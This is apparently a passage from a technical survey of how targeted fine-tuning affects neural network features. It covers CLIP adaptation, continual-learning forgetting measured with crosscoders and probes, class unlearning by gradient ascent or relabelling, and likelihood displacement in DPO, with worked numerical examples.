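Tu and colleagues also tried updating only the averages and variances stored in the batch normalisation layers, using the new pictures but changing no weights. Non-target accuracy on Office-Home rose from 65.7% to 67.5%. This suggests that a model can get some of the benefit of adapting to a new style without training on any classes, and without the loss that came with that training.

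Their comparison across tasks comes closest to removing the shared style. They fine-tuned CLIP on one dataset, such as CIFAR-100 or Flowers102, and tested it on others, using readouts made from each test dataset's class names. The classes used for fine-tuning were no longer possible answers, so a bias towards them could not cause errors. Accuracy still fell, especially on tasks similar to the training task. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only the level of the logits suffers. The account of shared features fits better, because similar tasks activate more of the same features, and the test pictures could not benefit as much from a newly learned style. The test can't distinguish damaged features from features that no longer match CLIP's text readouts.

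The exceptions in the VTAB results of Mai and colleagues suggest further limits. On Flowers102, the nearest-class-mean score fell by 3.6 points for the missing classes and by 10.3 points for the target classes themselves. Its training set has only ten pictures per class, so the features probably adapted to chance details of those pictures. The score for missing classes also fell by about 1 point on SUN397, a set of scenes, and by about 0.3 points on Resisc45, a set of satellite pictures.

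The camera-trap pictures of iWildCam, which motivated the research, gave the least encouraging result. They are split by date, so the network trains on the species that appeared first and is tested on later pictures. Accuracy on the species missing from training fell from 25.9% to 0.6%. Accuracy when choosing only among those species also fell, from 33.9% to 27.3%, while the nearest-class-mean score barely changed (32.0% to 31.8%). This suggests readout misalignment, which a constant can't repair, and the area under the curve fell from 0.156 to 0.130. Mai and colleagues attribute the result to seasonal differences between the training and test pictures, which is a fair explanation, but many real deployments will have such differences.

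The drop in accuracy on the missing classes also depends on the architecture. On ImageNet-S, fine-tuning lowered this accuracy from 23.4% to 5.3% for the ResNet-50, but only from 21.9% to 19.3% for a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The nearest-class-mean score rose by about 17 to 19 points in both, so similar improvements in features can come with very different amounts of bias.

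### Later work on vision-language models

Later research on fine-tuned CLIP looked more closely at confidence. In that research, "calibration" usually means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, rather than the constant that Mai and colleagues added. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points.

*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) compares the logits at every epoch of fine-tuning with those of the original model. In the first epochs, the expected calibration error (ECE) falls, particularly on classes missing from the training data. Accuracy on the trained classes then levels off, but the logits keep moving away from their original values. In the last epochs, accuracy on the missing classes declines and the ECE rises markedly.

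Cross-entropy training would produce the middle phase, because the gradient on the correct logit never quite reaches zero and the logits keep spreading after the model's answers are right. The late decline in accuracy is harder to reconcile with the results of Mai and colleagues, who found that accuracy among the missing classes rose early and then stayed stable. Whether the two results conflict depends on which classes the model can choose from in the test. If these include the trained classes, growing logit bias could explain the decline, but if they are only the missing classes, the model has become worse at telling them apart. The length of training may also explain the difference. Either way, an experiment that tests only the final network could miss an earlier period when accuracy on the missing classes had improved.

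*M-PFT* (2026) reports a related effect for prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP by learning a few vectors that enter the text encoder along with each class name. It compares nine prompt tuning methods on ten sets of closely related classes. On classes outside the training data, untuned CLIP has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.43. ProDA raises this to 9.03 and CoOp to 12.63, although prompt tuning tends to improve accuracy on these classes.

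CoOp leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the effect on untrained classes must come from their readouts, not from the image features. The text encoder processes every class name together with the same learned vectors, so adjusting these vectors for the trained classes also alters the readouts of the untrained ones. Masking the untrained classes out of the softmax would keep their readouts fixed in an ordinary classifier, but not in CLIP, where the readouts also share parameters.

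## Following features while classes are trained in sequence

In continual learning, a network learns its classes in stages. Each stage is a targeted update in which the new classes are the targets and all classes from earlier stages are non-target classes. In the task-incremental setting, every stage has its own group of readouts with its own softmax, so each update is masked. Researchers tell the network at test time which group to choose from. In the class-incremental setting, a single softmax covers every class learned so far, so each stage is an all-logit update.

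### How a crosscoder follows one feature

Researchers can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each stage. Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next is hard because nobody knows a trained network's features in advance, and a direction that encodes fur at one checkpoint may encode something else at the next. Masip and colleagues estimate the features with a crosscoder, an extension of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list.

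A crosscoder does the same for several checkpoints at once. If aₜ(x) is the activation vector of checkpoint t for picture x, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature activations from all the checkpoints together:

f(x) = g(Σₜ Eₜ aₜ(x) + b)

The function g keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A separate matrix for each checkpoint then reconstructs that checkpoint's activation vector from the common list:

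aₜ(x) ≈ Dₜ f(x) + bₜ

Column i of Dₜ estimates the feature vector φᵢ at checkpoint t. Because all checkpoints share f(x), column i represents the same pattern in each one, so its length and direction are comparable across checkpoints. If the column for stripes goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), the feature's length has halved. If it instead goes to (0.6, 0.8), it has kept its length and turned by 53 degrees.

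### Five pairs of classes

Masip and colleagues applied this to a small vision transformer with six layers and 128 dimensions. They trained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in five pairs: dog and truck, cat and automobile, horse and bird, frog and deer, airplane and ship. Each pair had its own readouts, and the model made 100 passes over each pair's data. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds and fitted a new crosscoder each time, with 192 features, six of which could be active at once. For each pair they followed the five features with the highest product of contribution and alignment, that is, features that predicted the labels well and that the readouts used.

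Accuracy on each pair fell as the network learned later ones. In the last layer, the important features grew while the network trained on their pair and mostly shrank afterwards. However, the features of the first pair grew longer after the network trained on the second. Dog and truck have natural counterparts in cat and automobile, and the features contributed to both pairs in similar ways, so training on the second pair seems to have amplified features that play the same role in both. The important features' overlap with other features changed little.

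The important features remained active on later pictures, but their contribution changed a lot. This resembles the harmful case in the feature-reader model, where a feature is active but the new labels don't use it in the old way. Many of these features seem to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass, which could easily appear in pictures of several pairs. Weight decay was zero in these runs, so it cannot explain the shrinkage.

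Masip and colleagues tested whether accuracy had fallen only because the old readouts no longer fit the features. They built new readouts from the current feature vectors, weighting each vector by its original importance. This restored accuracy for the first pair but helped the others only marginally. They conclude that fading features were the main cause of the lost accuracy.

That conclusion is tentative because the rebuilt readout would still have ranked the two classes correctly if all the features had shrunk by the same factor. Its failure therefore requires something besides uniform shrinkage, such as uneven fading, interference from stronger features that overlap with the faded ones, or errors in the crosscoder. A newly trained linear probe would be a stricter test.

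When the study was repeated with one readout per class, a single softmax and no mask, feature lengths and alignments fell less sharply, but overlap between features increased more as new pairs arrived. The same network trained on the same pictures can therefore forget its old classes in different ways, depending on which logits enter the loss.

The method could exaggerate fading. A crosscoder's training penalty pushes a feature's column towards zero at any checkpoint that makes little use of the feature. Because f(x) is the same for all checkpoints, a detector that starts responding to a different pattern may also look like an old feature that has shrunk. Choosing the top five features could also exaggerate fading. A feature is chosen because its score is high at one checkpoint, so on average it would score lower at the others even if the scores only fluctuated at random. The growth after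 the second pair shows that this selection can't explain everything, but a comparison with randomly chosen features would help show how much it does explain.

Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary. They warn that such dictionaries can learn different features when trained with different seeds, or split one feature into several. They have not tested how much either problem affects their conclusions.

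### Which layers change

Earlier work found most of the damage in the layers near the output. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three kinds of convolutional network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate readout for each group. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare each layer's activations before and after the second stage. The lower layers barely changed, while the upper layers changed a great deal.

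Two interventions support this. When Ramasesh and colleagues froze the lowest few layers during the second stage, the network learned the new classes about as well as it did without freezing. When they restored the highest layers to their state after the first stage, accuracy on the old classes rose significantly, much more than when they restored the lowest layers. The restored upper layers could still use the output of the retrained lower ones, so the lower features can't have changed much in the ways that mattered to the upper layers.

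A large change in the activations need not destroy information, though. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* repeated the experiment and trained a linear probe for the old classes on each block of layers. These are the results for a ResNet, next to the CKA values that Ramasesh and colleagues had measured:

| Block | Probe before second stage | Probe after second stage | Change | CKA |
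|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearest the input) | 63.5% | 64.6% | +1.1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 71.3% | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| 5 (nearest the output) | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 | 0.22 |

In block 4, the similarity score fell to 0.31, but the probe's accuracy fell by only about one point. The network's own accuracy on the old classes dropped from about 85% to 64%, and only about a quarter of that loss remained with a new probe on the last block. The old readouts received no gradient in the second stage, so the rest of the loss came from features moving away from those the readouts had been trained on.

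Masip and colleagues found that features in two earlier layers of their transformer grew longer and gained allocated capacity during later stages. They note that this differs from earlier reports that such layers stay stable. The findings may be compatible, because CKA ignores overall scale. The small probe gains in blocks 0 and 1 also fit, although changes of one point are weak evidence.

### Old readouts and new probes

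The gap between readouts and features widens over longer sequences. *Probing Representation Forgetting* trained a ResNet-18 on ten groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes, again with separate readouts. Right after the first group, the network classified those classes with about 82% accuracy. At the end of the sequence, accuracy on the same classes was:

| Training method | Network's own readouts | New linear probe |
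|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| replay, 5 pictures per class | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| replay, 20 pictures per class | 61.3% | 76.0% |

(Learning without Forgetting keeps the network's responses close to those of its earlier self, without storing old pictures.)

The larger replay buffer raised the network's own accuracy by 40 points but the probe's by only 11, so most of replay's gain here comes from a better fit between features and readouts. Under plain fine-tuning, quadrupling the network's width barely changed its own accuracy (from 20.8% to 21.2%) but raised the probe's from 64.8% to 70.5%. Ramasesh and colleagues also saw little benefit from width, but they measured only the network's own accuracy.

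It is tempting to read 64.8% as the share of old knowledge that survives. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that a probe can score well on classes the network has never trained on. They therefore divide the later loss by what the network gained from training on those classes:

relative forgetting = (accuracy right after − accuracy later) / (accuracy right after − accuracy just before)

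In an invented example with five classes, a probe's accuracy is 55% before the network trains on them, 75% right after and 57% later, a loss of 18 points. The accuracy of the network's own readouts goes from 20% (chance) to 75% and then to 25%, a loss of 50 points. As fractions of the accuracy gained in training, the two losses are nearly equal, at 0.90 and 0.91.

Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 groups of five classes from MiniImageNet in sequence. Except on the first few groups, both the probe and the network's own readouts lost almost everything they had gained. To explain the exceptions, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one group left out, then probed both networks on that group. By the end of training, the difference between the two networks was close to zero, so the features that seemed to survive from the early groups were ones the network could also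 have learned from the other groups.

A probe score can thus stay stable while the features change. The network may lose features specific to its old classes and gain general ones from the new classes. Hess and colleagues show that this loss still leaves the network with worse features for classes it hasn't seen. When they combined the features of copies saved after each stage, so that nothing was forgotten, the result was substantially better for a group of classes that no copy had trained on.

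Lanzillotta and colleagues asked how much replay it takes to prevent each kind of forgetting. They trained ResNets and vision transformers on three image datasets, each in ten stages, with buffers that ranged from no old images to all of them. Small buffers kept the old classes linearly separable in the features, but preserving the network's own accuracy took far larger ones, and the gap between the network's accuracy and that of a linear probe closed only near full replay. Networks pretrained on ImageNet lost almost no probe accuracy. By the argument of Hess and colleagues, this is partly because such networks could already separate the classes, so training in sequence had little to add or destroy.

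They attribute the gap to the readouts. After long training, a network maps the few stored pictures of a class to almost the same point, while other pictures of that class remain spread out. Many readouts then classify the stored pictures perfectly, and nothing in training favors the one that suits the whole class.

The claim in the paper's title that "features stay" is less true in a crowded layer. In one experiment, Lanzillotta and colleagues passed the features of all 100 CIFAR-100 classes through ten dimensions and replayed 5% of the old pictures. With one softmax over all classes, accuracy on old classes fell by 52 points for the network itself and 26 points for the probe. With a separate readout for each of the four stages, the losses were 18 and 15 points. The two settings are not directly comparable, since choosing among 25 classes is easier than choosing among 100. But 26 points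 is a large loss for features that replay is supposed to protect, and it fits the idea that rearranging overlapping features does permanent damage.

Without replay, they find that the network soon represents old classes like classes it was never trained on. The differences between the new classes' average activations span a subspace, and shortly after a new stage begins, the old classes' averages lose almost all of their component in it. The features that still distinguish the old classes lie in the remaining directions, where weight decay still affects them but gradients no longer do. According to their theorem, each step late in training multiplies these features by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay.

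Their CIFAR-100 runs with a ResNet used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, so each step removes one part in 100,000 of the remainder. If the formula held throughout, 86% of the remainder would survive one stage of about 15,600 steps, and about a quarter would survive nine stages. Weight decay also limits the growth of the new classes' features, which would otherwise obscure the remainder, so turning it off isn't an obvious remedy.

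### Which classes suffer most

Ramasesh and colleagues also varied how similar the new classes were to the old ones, and at first the results seemed to conflict. A network trained to distinguish two objects, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when it next learned two other objects than when it learned two animals. But when a network first learned two animals and two objects together, training it on two new objects made it forget the old objects more than the old animals.

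Ramasesh and colleagues argue that similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only on ships and trucks has not learned to represent animals differently from objects, so animals activate many of the same features but use them differently. After training on both kinds, the features of animals and objects are less similar, and training on one disturbs the other less. Adding a third category of miscellaneous pictures to the first stage, to encourage this separation, could make forgetting milder. When the researchers blended the new pictures and labels with the old ones in varying proportions, forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

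Their experiment on CIFAR-100 most closely resembles updating an existing classifier. The network had one readout for each of six broad classes. The second stage replaced the animals in two of them, "small mammals" and "medium mammals". For example, possums and raccoons replaced foxes and porcupines as the medium mammals. Among the other four classes, accuracy fell more for large carnivores than for electrical devices, food containers or vehicles.

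This seems to contradict Mai and colleagues, who found that classes similar to the targets gained the most. But Ramasesh and colleagues measured the network's own accuracy, which logit bias also lowers. A network biased towards raccoons will mislabel more bears than televisions as raccoons, even if its features for bears are intact. A calibrated score or a probe for each class would show whether the carnivores' features had also been damaged.

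### Taking the old classes out of the softmax

Because of the suppressive term, all-logit training should push active features away from the readouts of old classes, and a mask should prevent this. Separate readouts act as such a mask, so comparing the two versions of the CIFAR-10 study roughly tests this prediction. The old readouts' alignment with their features declined more gradually in the version without a mask, which goes against a simple reading of the prediction. Masip and colleagues point to the complicated dynamics of cross-entropy and leave the question open.

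Timing might explain part of it, since the push depends on how strongly the network confuses new pictures with old classes. When training on ships begins, the network may be almost certain that they are trucks, so the push away from the truck readout has a weight near 1. Once the network assigns ship pictures a 0.95 probability of being ships, the weights for all the old classes add up to at most 0.05. Most of the suppression would then occur early in a stage, and measurements taken only at the end could miss it. In the version without a mask, the truck readout can also change, so its alignment with the features can recover or decline for reasons unrelated to suppression.

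Caccia and colleagues tested a mask more directly, in networks that see each new picture only once and replay some old ones. With ordinary replay, the features of new classes initially overlap with those of old classes, and the old features change abruptly as the network separates the two. Their mask leaves the old classes out of the softmax for new pictures but includes all classes for replayed ones. This reduced the abrupt change and improved accuracy, as one would expect if much of the harm from the suppressive term occurs when new classes arrive.

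However, the experiment can't isolate that term, because the replayed pictures keep training the old readouts and features. A cleaner test would drop the replay, switch only the mask on and off, and measure the old feature vectors every few steps after new classes arrive.

Masking also has limits. In the CIFAR-10 study, the features of the first four pairs faded even though each pair had its own softmax, so the target readouts alone can apparently cause considerable damage.

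### Measuring conflict between gradients

Another approach compares the gradients of different classes instead of their features. If two classes' gradients have a negative cosine similarity, a small gradient step that lowers one class's loss raises the other's. Singhal and Soni (2026), in *Class-Specific Branch Attention for Mitigating Gradient Interference under Class Imbalance*, measured this in a convolutional network that sorts pictures of solar panels into six classes, some much rarer than others. They computed each class's gradient with respect to the network's parameters at the end of training.

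The average cosine over all pairs of classes was −0.077, with a standard deviation of 0.331. Because the mean is near zero and the spread is wide, training on one class must help some of the others. Among pairs of a common and a rare class, the six with the strongest conflict had an average cosine of −0.236.

As with the ultrasound images of Kim and colleagues, the negative average is weak evidence of conflict over features, because different labels produce opposing errors anyway. If the network spreads the probability it doesn't give the correct class evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, the logit errors for two pictures from different classes have a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.2 for six classes. The cosine between the pictures' readout gradients is this value multiplied by the cosine between their activation vectors. If the activation cosine were 0.4, the readout gradients would have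 a cosine of −0.08, about the measured average, even without any conflict over features. Computing the cosines for the feature extractor alone would remove the readouts' contribution, but the errors passed down from the logits would still oppose each other.

Results from Singhal and Soni's proposed remedy show that this measure tracks performance only loosely. Their original network ends by adding the outputs of three parallel branches, and the remedy lets each branch learn its own weighting of the shared features. For the rarest class, physical damage, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) doubled from 0.261 to 0.522, yet the average cosine became slightly more negative, at −0.096. They emphasise that the cosine's spread narrowed from 0.331 to 0.313, but such a small change hardly explains the doubled score, and the layers that compute the weightings also gave the network a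 third more parameters.

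## Updates that push an output down

Some targeted updates are meant to make a network worse at something. Engineers may want a classifier to stop recognising a class, a task researchers call machine unlearning, or a language model to stop giving a certain kind of answer. The simplest update of this kind is gradient ascent, an ordinary training step with its sign reversed.

### The tiger step in reverse

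With r again as the average readout of the rival classes, a reversed step changes the activation vector of the training picture by

Δh = −η (1 − pₜ)(wₜ − r)

A feature now grows if the rivals' weights on it are larger than the target's. On the tiger photo, stripes change by −0.013 and hooves by +0.106, so the zebra logit rises by 0.187 instead of falling. The network gets worse at recognising this tiger mainly by representing hooves that aren't in the photo, while stripes, the only real evidence for a tiger, hardly change.

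The factor 1 − pₜ, which shrinks during ordinary training, grows under gradient ascent. These are the results of repeating the reversed step on the tiger photo, with the features and the readouts both free to move:

| Steps taken | p(tiger) | p(zebra) | p(horse) | strength of hooves | growth of hooves in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.825 | 0.080 | 0.70 | 0.197 |
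| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 1.91 | 0.326 |

After ten steps the network gives "tiger" a probability of almost zero for the photo, yet the hooves feature grows three times as fast as at the start. Part of the acceleration comes from the factor 1 − pₜ, which has risen from 0.53 to almost 1. The rest comes from the features and readouts, which enlarge each other because the gradient for each is proportional to the size of the other. The objective doesn't limit this growth, because gradient ascent minimises log pₜ, which has no lower bound. Ren notes more generally that many ascent methods only reverse the sign of the learning rate, and so lose the convergence guarantees of gradient descent.

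The runaway also affects classes that have little to do with tigers. A horse photo with one unit of hooves and no stripes starts with a logit of 2 for both horse and zebra. Ten reversed steps on the tiger photo change the zebra readout from (2, 2) to (2.82, 2.61) and barely change the horse readout. Even if the horse photo's features stay the same, its logits become 2.61 for zebra and 2.03 for horse.

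### Where the probability goes

When an update lowers one class's probability, the other classes must gain the same amount in total. Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that most of these other classes can still lose probability, because the most likely class gains what they lose as well as what the lowered class loses. They call this the squeezing effect.

Their proof holds the features fixed and updates only the readouts. A reversed step then raises each non-target logit in proportion to its own class's current probability. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the step pushes down the last one. With a step size of 1 (the learning rate times the squared length of the activation vector), the logits change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the probabilities become 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle class loses about half its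 probability even though its logit rises, and this loss accounts for about 85% of the top class's gain.

Ren and Sutherland prove that pushing a class down always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most probable other class. The effect on the remaining classes depends on the starting distribution. In a simulation with 50 classes, a step from a nearly flat distribution spread the lost probability evenly over the other classes. When the distribution had several peaks and the step pushed down the highest, the gains went to the other peaks. When the step pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the highest peak grew and even the next most probable classes fell sharply.

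A class that engineers want to remove usually starts with a high probability on its own pictures, so squeezing is relatively mild in the early steps. But many ascent steps drive that probability towards zero, where squeezing is most severe. The tiger example shows this transition, although its features also change. The horse probability rises from 0.063 to 0.085 in the first four steps, then falls to 0.006 as nearly all the probability moves to zebra.

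### Relabelling instead of ascent

Relabelling avoids the runaway by giving pictures of the removed class a wrong label and then training as usual. The loss has a lower bound, so the pushes fade once the network has learned the new labels. The choice of label matters for the features, however. On the tiger photo, one step of each kind has these effects, with random labels averaged over zebra and horse:

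| Update | push on tiger | push on zebra | push on horse | change in (stripes, hooves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | −0.53 | +0.47 | +0.06 | (−0.013, +0.106) |
| random wrong label | −0.47 | +0.03 | +0.44 | (−0.087, +0.094) |
| always labelled zebra | −0.47 | +0.53 | −0.06 | (+0.013, +0.094) |

Random labels weaken the stripes feature almost seven times as much as ascent does, because half the time the label is "horse", a class with no weight on stripes. This harms the zebra class, which needs stripes. Labelling the photo "zebra" leaves the feature intact. *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025) argues for labels from similar classes on these grounds. It assigns each picture the class whose predicted probability is closest to that of the true class, so that the update differs less from one with the original label.

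### What removal costs the remaining classes

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, compared several removal methods on the same classifiers. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the removed class with ordinary training on the others. SalUn uses random labels but updates only the weights with the largest gradients for the removed class. These are the average accuracies on the remaining classes, in per cent, after removing one class from CIFAR-100 or from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes:

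| Method | CIFAR-100, own readouts | CIFAR-100, new probe | Tiny-ImageNet, own readouts | Tiny-ImageNet, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.6 | 74.5 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| NegGrad+ | 69.9 | 72.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| random labels | 72.3 | 73.1 | 65.5 | 64.1 |
| SalUn | 73.0 | 73.3 | 65.5 | 64.1 |

Ascent did the most damage. On CIFAR-100, new readouts recover more than half of the lost accuracy, so readout misalignment or bias caused much of that loss. On Tiny-ImageNet, almost two thirds of the loss remains with new readouts, which suggests damage to the features.

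A targeted update alone would probably do worse than NegGrad+, which keeps training on the remaining classes. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) note in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* that plain gradient ascent makes the network much less useful, and that NegGrad+ was a response to this.

These averages could also hide damage to a few classes. If five of the 99 remaining CIFAR-100 classes each lost 30 points, the average would fall by only 1.5. If the shared-features account is right, the losses should be concentrated in classes similar to the removed one, but Gao and colleagues' averages can't confirm this.

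Less direct evidence also supports this. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) removed 100 ImageNet classes at a time, chosen either at random or because they resembled the classes of another dataset, such as Office-Home. Similarity between representations fell more when the removed classes resembled the other dataset's. This suggests larger, though not necessarily harmful, changes to the features that similar pictures use.

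In language models, the damage more clearly increases with similarity to what is being forgotten. *TOFU* (2024) is a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of those authors. In one run with Llama-2-7B, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, as did answers about the authors it was meant to forget. Answers about real authors deteriorated less.

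### Is the removed class still there?

Each of the three methods left the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Gao and colleagues with 0% accuracy on the removed class. Tests of the features gave a different picture. Here are the accuracies on the removed class, in per cent, with a network trained from scratch without that class as a control:

| Network | own readouts | new probe | nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
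| original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 0 | 67.1 | 52.0 |
| random labels | 0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| SalUn | 0 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| trained without the class | 0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |

The control matters because, as Hess and colleagues pointed out, a probe can score well on classes the network never trained on. In Gao and colleagues' control, it scores 77%. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) argues for this reason that a probe's accuracy means little without a retrained network for comparison. Yong and colleagues tested four other removal methods on CIFAR-10 and interpret the resulting probe accuracies of 70% to 83% as evidence that the class remains in the network. That range includes the control's 77%, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The 92% probe accuracy after relabelling is much harder to explain unless features of the class survived.

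Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to misalignment between the features and the readouts. Late in training, classifiers tend towards neural collapse, in which the pictures in each class map to nearly the same point, the class averages spread out evenly, and each readout lines up with its own class's average. Gao and colleagues prove that if ascent starts from this state and the class averages stay fixed, the removed class's readout ends up pointing directly away from its class average. Each of the other readouts gains a component towards that average, as the zebra readout did in the tiger example.

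If removal works that way, changing only the readouts should be enough. When Gao and colleagues froze the features and removed one CIFAR-100 class by gradient ascent, accuracy on that class still fell to 0%. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 73.3%, compared with 69.9% when everything was trained. But when they removed ten classes, accuracy on the remaining classes was lower with the features frozen (66.9%) than with everything trained (70.8%).

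Tying each readout to its class average prevents the network from suppressing a class just by turning its readout away. Combined with UNSIR, a method that trains on noise designed to raise the loss, this lowered the probe's accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class to 31% and reduced accuracy on the other classes by about two points. It worked badly when combined with random labels, as the network's own output was still correct for 81% of the pictures it was supposed to forget.

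### Limiting which weights change

SalUn's premise is that some weights matter especially for the removed class, so changing only those weights should remove the class more cleanly. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested this by changing either a random selection of weights of the same size as SalUn's or weights without restriction. They kept the loss, learning rate and training time the same. They removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn, with three random seeds, then tried to recognise it from the average feature vector of five pictures.

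The five-picture test recovered 93.2% of the removed class's pictures with SalUn's weight selection, 93.9% with a random selection and 93.6% with no restriction on which weights could change. It recovered 41.5% with a retrained network and 25.5% with an untrained one. The selection therefore made no detectable difference to how much of the class survived. On CIFAR-100 the test was too noisy to show whether the selection mattered, but the three versions were again equivalent when measured with a linear probe.

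Habbati and colleagues found two reasons. First, about 92% of the squared gradient for the removed class was already in the last two blocks and the readouts, so every version changed much the same part of the network. Second, the weights SalUn selected for one class overlapped with those it selected for other classes as much as with a selection based on the remaining data. When classes share most of their features, few weights may belong to just one class.

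On CIFAR-10, the classifier also assigned the removed pictures to the same wrong class regardless of which weights could change. The training labels were random, so this pattern presumably comes from features the classes already shared.

Flipped readouts do not explain every case. Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the readouts, so that only earlier layers could change. The network still stopped predicting the removed class, although a linear probe could still find it. Because the readouts were frozen, the misalignment must have come from changes in the features.

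### Entangled data

Zhao and colleagues asked whether forgetting does more harm when the data to forget and the data to keep lie close together in feature space. They measured this entanglement by dividing the spread within the two sets by the distance of the sets' averages from the overall average, so a higher score means more overlap. On CIFAR-10, they chose sets of 3,000 pictures to forget, with scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

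Zhao and colleagues compared the network with one retrained without the pictures to be forgotten. Their score multiplies three terms, one each for the forgotten, kept and test pictures. Each term is one minus the difference in accuracy between the two networks, so a difference of 10 points on all three gives 0.73. Every method scored lower on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one, and relabelling methods did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a picture to forget lies next to one to keep, training the network to give the first a wrong label also makes it give the second that label.

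This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that relabelling did less harm than ascent. But Zhao and colleagues removed individual pictures from classes that the network still had to recognise, so a dog picture to be forgotten could have features close to those of dog pictures to be kept. A whole class usually forms its own cluster, so fewer of the pictures to be kept are close enough for the network to mislabel them.

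They selected the sets by each picture's distance from the average of all the data, so the sets may differ in other ways, such as how typical their pictures are. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) makes this kind of objection to earlier work in general. For each of three removal methods, including a weighted form of gradient ascent, it keeps the data and the method fixed and varies only the entanglement in the model. It concludes that entanglement makes the collateral damage worse.

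*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that language models initially recalled a fact more easily if it had many connections to other facts (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After gradient ascent to remove facts, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the correlation became negative in all eight combinations of model and subject (−0.14 to −0.25). The paper attributes this reversal to shared parameters, which gradient ascent on many related facts disturbs repeatedly. The correlations after removal are weak, though, and account for at most about 6% of the variation.

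### Lowering one response and losing the other

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one dispreferred, to widen the gap between their log-probabilities. The model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) through a softmax, as a classifier chooses a class. DPO's updates shrink as the gap widens, unlike those of plain gradient ascent. But the gap can widen even when both responses become less likely. If the preferred log-probability falls by 1 and the dispreferred one by 3, the gap grows by 2 and the loss falls.

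*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. In the simplest case, where each response is a single token, the softmax terms for the two responses cancel, and the step moves the activation vector along the difference between their readouts, w₊ − w₋. Any other token gains to the extent that its readout points in the same direction.

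Suppose the preferred answer "No" has the readout (2, 2), "Never" has (2, 6) and "Yes" has (−2, 0), with probabilities of 0.80, 0.02 and 0.18. The readout of "No" minus that of "Never" is (0, −4), so the step lowers the activation of the second feature, which might represent emphasis. A step of size 0.025 lowers the logit of "No" by 0.2 and that of "Never" by 0.6, and leaves that of "Yes" unchanged. The update to the readouts themselves raises the logit of "No" by only about 0.04. The probability of "No" therefore falls to 0.78, while that of "Yes" rises to 0.21. In this one-token case, the readout update always raises the probability of the preferred answer, so the drop must come from the change to the shared features.

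Razin and colleagues found much larger effects in real models. They trained each model on one prompt at a time, each asking whether it agreed with a statement, and averaged the results over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely.

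Longer responses add a path through the readouts, because updating them at one token also affects every other token with a similar activation vector. Razin and colleagues turn this into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. Let S₊ be the sum of the activation vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and S₋ the same sum for the dispreferred one:

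CHES = S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊

A higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, the pairs in a preference dataset were ranked by score, and 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking were used for separate training runs. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, while training on pairs with low scores raised it. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses nor the similarity of their final activation vectors predicted displacement. The raw score depends on length because nearly all the inner products are positive, so a long dispreferred response raises it. A version that corrects for length was therefore used to filter data.

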